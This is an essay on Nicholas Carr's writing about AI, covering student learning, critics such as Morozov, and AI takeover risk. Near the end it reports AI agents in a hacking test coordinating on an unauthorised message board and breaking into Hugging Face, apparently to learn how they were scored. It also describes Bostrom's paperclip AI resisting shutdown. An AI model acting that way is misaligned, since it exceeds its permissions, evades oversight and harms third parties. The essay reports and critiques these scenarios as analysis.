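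Carr thought the biggest problem with students having chatbots write their papers was that they don't learn, though most of the public argument had been about cheating. A teacher assigns a paper so that the student will read sources critically, put evidence together, form a thesis and argue for it. The teacher can't watch the student do this work, so the paper is graded in its place. Once the student has it back, Carr wrote, "the paper can be thrown away." If a chatbot writes the paper, the grade doesn't measure the student's work, and the student misses the exercise the paper was meant to provide. Supervised exams would fix the grading problem, but they wouldn't by themselves make students do the reading and writing.

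The post builds on research into automation at work. When a machine takes over a task, Carr wrote, the person's skill may grow, wither or never develop, and a lot depends on how much of the skill the person already has. An expert who hands over routine steps can move on to harder ones. Students are mostly beginners, so they are the likeliest never to develop the skill. Critics of automation call it deskilling when a skill withers or never develops. Carr had been writing about deskilling for more than a decade, and *Articles*, the list of selected work on his website, includes "The Great Forgetting" (2013) and "Automation Makes Us Dumb" (2014).

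This also explains how Carr could admire Vara's story and still object to students using chatbots to write their essays. Vara already knew how to write, and she used the program to help her write about a subject she had been avoiding.

His best-known line from the post is that a B student with a chatbot "can produce A work while turning into a C student". Teachers can normally infer a student's ability from the quality of the work. Carr claims that the work can now improve while the student's ability declines, and that the better grade hides the decline from everyone, including the student.

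Carr thinks learning has to be hard, because "unchallenged, the mind learns nothing". In *Writing, Friction, and Ghoulish AI*, an interview with Leake (2025), he said more broadly that technology often makes complex activities frictionless and superficial.

### What the experiments found

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, came closest to testing the line about the B student. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher went over some mathematics and the students then practised on problems. One group had only notes and textbooks, another had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and hold back the answer. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without help.

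Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems and 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the version that gave hints scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam. The historian Dan Cohen cited the experiment in his newsletter as one of several that "should give us pause".

With the ordinary chatbot, the same students produced better work and learned less, which is very close to what Carr described. They also didn't think they had learned less. Carr makes a related point about whole generations in his post "Flame and Filament", where he writes that older people die and take with them "their knowledge of what was lost".

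Some of the 17% may instead be due to wrong answers from the ordinary chatbot. It got the problems right only about half the time, while the researchers had given the hint-giving version the correct solutions. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, but that would also make copying from it more tempting. The 17% is a comparison with classmates who had practised from textbooks. It doesn't show that anyone lost an ability they already had, which is the more natural reading of "turning into a C student".

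Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT studied essay writing, which is closer to Carr's subject, but with only 54 people. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), three groups of 18 wrote short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while headsets recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two in each of the other groups. Nine people from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools returned for a fourth session, in which they switched conditions.

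The gap in quotation is large even for groups this small, but unsurprising, because people remember sentences they composed themselves. It supports Carr's point that someone can produce an essay without doing the mental work. It doesn't show what anyone learned about the essay's subject, and groups of nine are too small to establish the long-term "cognitive debt" that the researchers warned about. n+1 also reported that the ChatGPT users kept repeating the same few phrases. Those phrases probably came straight from the model, so the repetition isn't good evidence for Carr's claim that users take on a model's point of view.

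In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a very different result from a study of 194 Harvard undergraduates. Over two weeks of an introductory physics course, each student took one lesson in class, working through problems with classmates and instructors, and another at home with an AI tutor. On tests straight after the lessons, the typical gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class. The researchers estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching method. Students typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson with the tutor, compared with an hour in class.

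The instructors had built this tutor carefully, writing out the solutions in advance and telling it to take students through one step at a time without giving everything away. The test came immediately afterwards and covered two lessons, so the trial didn't measure what the students remembered months later. The result is still a problem for Carr's emphasis on difficulty. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, so at least some of the friction in an ordinary class wasn't teaching them anything. The trial doesn't contradict his more careful claim, since the students still had to do the physics.

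Microsoft (2025) reviewed research on AI and learning outcomes and reached a similarly divided conclusion. It warned that using generative AI without teaching guardrails can harm critical thinking, but saw promise in experimental tutors that build in proven teaching methods. It also noted that most tools so far had been ChatGPT or something like it with instructions to act as a teacher, which it judged insufficient. The warning is more persuasive than the optimism because Microsoft sells AI to schools.

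So Carr is probably right about a learner who asks a chatbot for the essay or the solution, which is the easiest way to use an ordinary chatbot. His argument doesn't apply to a chatbot tutor that makes the learner do the work, or to someone who uses a chatbot for a routine memo and had nothing to learn from writing it. None of the three experiments followed anyone for a full school year, so the slow decline he fears is still a guess.

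### Morozov's objection and "Botched Little Animals"

Carr's critics on the left have asked why people use these tools. Evgeny Morozov (2015), a writer on technology and politics, raised the question years before ChatGPT in *The Taming of Tech Criticism*, a review of *The Glass Cage*. He granted that too much automation can erode skills. But he thought Carr could only "moralize and blame", attributing automation's appeal to confusion, infatuation or laziness and ignoring necessity. Morozov argued that people who are short of time use apps because they have to, while people who are "rich and have no need to work" can develop their skills much more easily.

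Morozov also thought that Carr accepted whatever choices the market offered. Carr had worried that self-driving cars would cost drivers a valuable skill. Morozov asked why people should have to choose between two kinds of car when a country could build good public transport, and whether Carr had heard of Denmark. When Carr regretted that software was eroding the skills of financial traders, Morozov asked, "How is this not good news?" Rob Lucas had made a milder form of this criticism in 2012, when he said Carr looked at technology like an interface designer. Morozov went further and gave up on any technology criticism, including his own earlier work, that was not part of a radical political project.

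In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, Carr agreed that the American debate needed more political criticism, including radical criticism, but objected to the idea that no other kind was legitimate. He placed himself in a tradition that starts from how tools shape people's experience, and denied that critics who attend to the personal must neglect the political. That is a good defence of his subject, but he didn't answer the points about cars, traders or free time, and the charge that he mistakes necessity for laziness was the most serious one in the review.

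The charge applies to students too. One student's comment in Nielsen's notes reads, "I am too far behind now to get by without using it". This student knows they aren't learning and hates it, so a lecture on the value of hard work would be useless. More teaching time or a course that lets people catch up might help. Carr's post on learning is less open to the charge than his book was, because in it he says people should worry less about students using AI to cheat and more about how AI cheats students.

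In his review, Morozov made fun of Carr's main practical proposal, that designers should build software that leaves some of the mental effort to the user. He compared it to making office workers save their files by hand. The Turkish experiment weakens this criticism. Its hint-giving chatbot is software of this kind, and its users avoided the loss that the other chatbot's users suffered. But Morozov's doubt about the market still stands, because a student who finds the tutor annoying can open ChatGPT in another tab, and no company has much reason to stop that.

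Carr later stated his own position more fully in "Botched Little Animals", a post on New Cartographies. He wrote that over the centuries people have pictured the brain as a hydraulic pump, a clock, a telephone exchange, a computer and now a language model, so when they build machines they also build ways of seeing themselves. He called technology "a repository of human desire" and concluded that a full critique of any machine must also be a critique of the desire behind it.

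Morozov would presumably ask whose desire this is. Students didn't build ChatGPT or decide that it should produce a finished essay on request. Carr's "we" covers engineers, owners and users, who had very different amounts of say in its design. But a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't account for someone using a phone to improve "I'll be home tomorrow", a message that takes longer to rewrite than to send.

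## Superintelligence and existential risk

In 2014, just after *The Glass Cage* came out, Carr wrote on Rough Type that he was "yawning" at the idea of AI as the greatest existential threat to humanity. An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Carr dismissed the fear that machines might act on desires of their own. About ten years later, he wrote that a critique of any machine must also be a critique of human desire.

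### The 2014 exchange

Carr wrote that computers could take over the world only if they became thoughtful enough to decide to do it, then devised a plan and carried it out. He accepted that this was possible but called the odds "exquisitely small". He thought the existential threats in the Bible, such as flood, famine, plague and war, were more worth worrying about.

A week later, a reply appeared on Futurisms, a blog run by The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. The reply was almost certainly by Charles T. Rubin, because when Carr commented that he was enjoying the author's new book, the author named it as *Eclipse of Man*. Rubin's book, which The New Atlantis had just published, is about transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology.

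Rubin granted that Carr might be right about the odds, but he had two objections. Carr had said that the hopes of building conscious machines "for the near future" rested on "faith, not reason". Rubin pointed out that this did not rule out conscious machines in the far future, and that work done now might lay the groundwork for them. He also objected to the comparison with famine and plague. Everyone agrees that those are bad and spends money to prevent them, whereas some people were trying to create machine minds, with much of the tech world on their side. A few even regarded the threat to humanity as "the feature and not the bug".

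Carr replied that he was happy to extend his scepticism to the far future, and had mentioned the near future only because the prophets of an AI apocalypse did. He agreed "absolutely" that the builders' attitude was worrying, but he worried more about the spread of this "misanthropic attitude" than about the chance that anyone would achieve machine consciousness.

The first half of that answer made his forecast harder to defend. Doubting a timetable only requires showing that the predicted dates are too early, but ruling out a takeover for good requires some account of what machines can never do, which Carr's comment didn't give. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by another sceptic, opens with a catastrophe that people did have grounds for calling unlikely. In 1945, American physicists analysed whether an atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. They found a satisfactory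 margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody had a comparable theory of artificial minds in 2014, so "exquisitely small" was a hunch, as were most of the confident predictions of doom.

### Bostrom's paperclips and the agents of 2026

Carr also estimated the odds of only one kind of takeover, in which a computer comes to want power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a different argument that year in his book *Superintelligence*. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier threat, including nuclear weapons.

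His best-known illustration is a hypothetical AI whose job is to make paperclips and which is far better than people at working out how to reach a goal. It begins by running its factory well. More metal and energy would let it make more paperclips, so it acquires them. If its owners switched it off, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. Human bodies and farmland are also made of atoms it could use, and it eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips, including humanity.

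Bostrom's scenario assumes that a very capable system can have a stupid goal, and that almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The machine doesn't hate anyone or want power for its own sake, and it doesn't have to be conscious. Critics can dispute both assumptions, or doubt that a real system would pursue one goal without limit. But Carr's 2014 post doesn't address either assumption, because he was arguing against the idea of a machine that decides it wants to rule the world.

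In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

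In *Fragments*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) quotes the podcaster Ezra Klein's conversation with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Klein observed that the agents had posted hundreds of thousands of messages without once asking the people at the company whether they wanted any of this.

These agents had more in common with Bostrom's machine than with Carr's. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to find out how they would be graded, and they attacked another company along the way. So large numbers of agents can coordinate and take serious unauthorised actions without first deciding to take over the world. The episode doesn't show that they could have kept control of anything against determined human opposition, or that they would have tried. They were also in a hacking test, where hacking is most likely. Controlling the world would be far harder than breaking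 into one company, and Carr's odds may still be right. But his reason for them is now much weaker, because he assumed that a machine would have to want power before it became dangerous.

Carr doesn't appear to have written about AI takeover in the second half of 2026, so it isn't clear whether the incident has changed his mind.

### From the machines to their builders

In March 2025, Carr returned to the other half of his answer to Rubin, his worry about the builders, in "Strong Men and Strong Machines" on New Cartographies. The post draws on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nielsen (2025), under the same title, copied out two of the Wiener passages that Carr used.

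One is Wiener's warning that machines will do what people ask, not what people "ought to ask them to do". This is very close to the paperclip problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, often quotes a similar warning that Wiener published in 1960. Wiener's warning also fits badly with Carr's 2014 post, which made fun of the idea of a scheming computer, because Wiener was worried about an obedient one.

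The other passage is a story about a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. He liked the mechanism because it showed how cleverly an inventor had overcome certain difficulties, and he had no particular interest in the music. Wiener thought this attitude admirable in a second-year high-school student, and left readers to judge how admirable it was in people on whom a country's cultural future depends.

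The story is a good description of someone who works on AI because the problem is interesting, but it leaves out money, which an engineer buying a piano for himself doesn't need to think about. It also doesn't show that curiosity about mechanisms leads to harm. Many useful inventions have come from people like Wiener's engineer.

In another post, Carr tried to explain the misanthropy he had mentioned to Rubin. He drew on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued about 75 years ago that people no longer see industrial products as things they made. Anders said people feel "Promethean shame" at having been born rather than manufactured, instead of pride in their machines. He wrote that when a person first meets a computer, it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Carr calls this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people confront generative AI, in a passage excerpted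 by the blog Desperado Philosophy.

Anders may be right about users, but he doesn't describe the builders well. He thought that anyone who looked at a computer and burst out with pride at human greatness would be a clown, "a figment of the imagination". But Elon Musk doesn't sound ashamed in the announcements Carr quotes in a later post.

### "Against Compression" and the proofs of 2026

Carr then criticized the AI industry's use of the word "intelligence". The industry's stated goal is AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In "Against Compression", from August 2025, Carr wrote that it really stands for "artificial generalizing intelligence", the ability to see common patterns in different things and derive rules from them. He thought this left out everything that frees people from rules and patterns,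 including imagination, metaphor, critical thinking, contemplation and a sense of beauty. "Against Compression" includes an extract from Nielsen, which says that the builders "reduce intelligence to that which their machines can do" and then call the machines intelligent.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI somewhat differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition is narrow, as Carr suspected, but it is limited by what someone will pay for. If a job required imagination, a system would need imagination, or some substitute for it, to do that job.

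Such a substitute could have appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI released AI solutions to two mathematical problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One concerns linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. The AI found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, the general version of a flat-sided solid such as a cube.

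The disproof is especially awkward for Carr because the AI showed that some shapes break a general rule mathematicians had proposed, which is nearly the reverse of spotting a common pattern and deriving a rule. He could reply that the machine reached the result by an enormous search through patterns and imagined nothing. If so, major open problems in mathematics can be settled without imagination, and the lack of it tells us less about what machines can't do. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so the results don't show that a model can judge a poem or a policy.

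In the same month, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of AI. In *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) found Alpöge's note announcing the proof "so clearly and beautifully human". He contrasted it with the AI companies' own publications, which are rarely signed and have become somewhat smoother as more machine-written text gets into them. Carr would recognise this as dead speech. Sloan's reaction supports Carr's view that readers can still care about having a person behind the words, but an AI system with no voice of its own can still do a great deal, and the danger from it depends on what it can do.

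The philosopher Shannon Vallor had made a similar complaint in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), arguing that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. The proofs can't refute this argument, because it is about what people should value. Carr's essay mixes that claim with a claim about the limits of machines, and the second claim has aged badly in little more than a year.

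Carr also had a point about power. He wrote that the industry had solved the problem of automated abstraction with huge quantities of data and computing, without an elegant theory of the mind. If progress depends on buying computers, the few companies that can afford them will have the most say in how the technology develops. Carr went on to call the designers of AI "brilliant but intellectually crippled" and compared them to Mark Zuckerberg, whom he considered socially awkward. The insult adds little, since the companies would have the same power if their engineers were more broadly educated.

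### "Is AI the Paperclip?"

In February 2026, Carr proposed reading Bostrom's thought experiment as a fable about the people who make AIs. "Are we not trapped in an 'AI maximizer' scenario?" he asked, in a passage that appears in Nielsen, in *Is AI the Paperclip?*. In his view, people were "madly harvesting the world's resources" to improve AI, just as Bostrom's machine harvests them to make paperclips. His main example was Musk, who had just announced that he was merging his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said that the combined company would be "scaling to make a sentient sun" and that in the long term AI could grow only in space. Carr wrote that this was exactly what Bostrom had predicted.

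The spending in 2026 helps explain why the fable appealed to him. According to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The companies say everyone will benefit. In an earlier post that Nielsen excerpts, Carr mocked the promise that data centres will one day make energy free, so nobody should mind how much of it they use now.

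AI data centres are still a long way from using up the world. According to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026), all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is less than 2% of the world's total.

Carr's comparison also has trouble with motives. The only goal of Bostrom's machine is to make paperclips, and much of the horror in the story comes from its never reconsidering that goal, as a person could. Amazon and Microsoft build data centres because they expect to make money from them, and they would presumably build fewer if customers stopped paying. Even Musk is an odd choice for a single-minded maximizer. In 2014 he said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Carr himself notes that Musk had misgivings and abandoned them. *The Rise and Fall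 of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026) reports that by October 2026 leading figures in Silicon Valley were starting to call publicly for a slowdown.

Musk's merger differs from Bostrom's prediction because Musk is doing what he says he intends to do, while Bostrom described a system that carries out its instructions in a way its makers never intended. The fable doesn't refute the thought experiment, because both could come true. People might pour money into AI obsessively and then lose control of what they built. The obsession would make losing control more likely, since builders in a hurry have less time to choose goals carefully and test the results.

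### Why the builders' motives matter

There is still a good case for Carr's interest in the people building AI, even if his estimate of the odds is wrong. In September 2026, several employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, took a position close to Carr's in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He answered that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and that the idea of AI designing ever better AI is a "trope" from the 1960s.

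Newport was writing two months before the optimization results, which make it harder to assume that models can't find ideas their makers lack. If he is still right, the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing a fantasy. If the employees are right, they are helping to build something that could kill a large part of humanity. Either way, the builders' attitude is worrying, as Rubin suggested to Carr in 2014, and it makes sense to ask why they keep going.

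O'Sullivan (2025) suggests part of an answer in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, where he argues that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Someone who believes both things can treat each new danger as another reason to build faster. Carr's approach is good at identifying this kind of reasoning, which a technical analysis of AI systems would probably miss. His approach is also more useful to voters and governments than a probability of doom, because they can change companies' incentives.

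But better motives wouldn't be enough. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted hundreds of its agents to attack Hugging Face. More cautious managers might have isolated the agents properly or noticed the message board sooner, but they would still have needed a reliable way to make the agents do what they meant. Despite his interest in Wiener, Carr has said little about how to find one.
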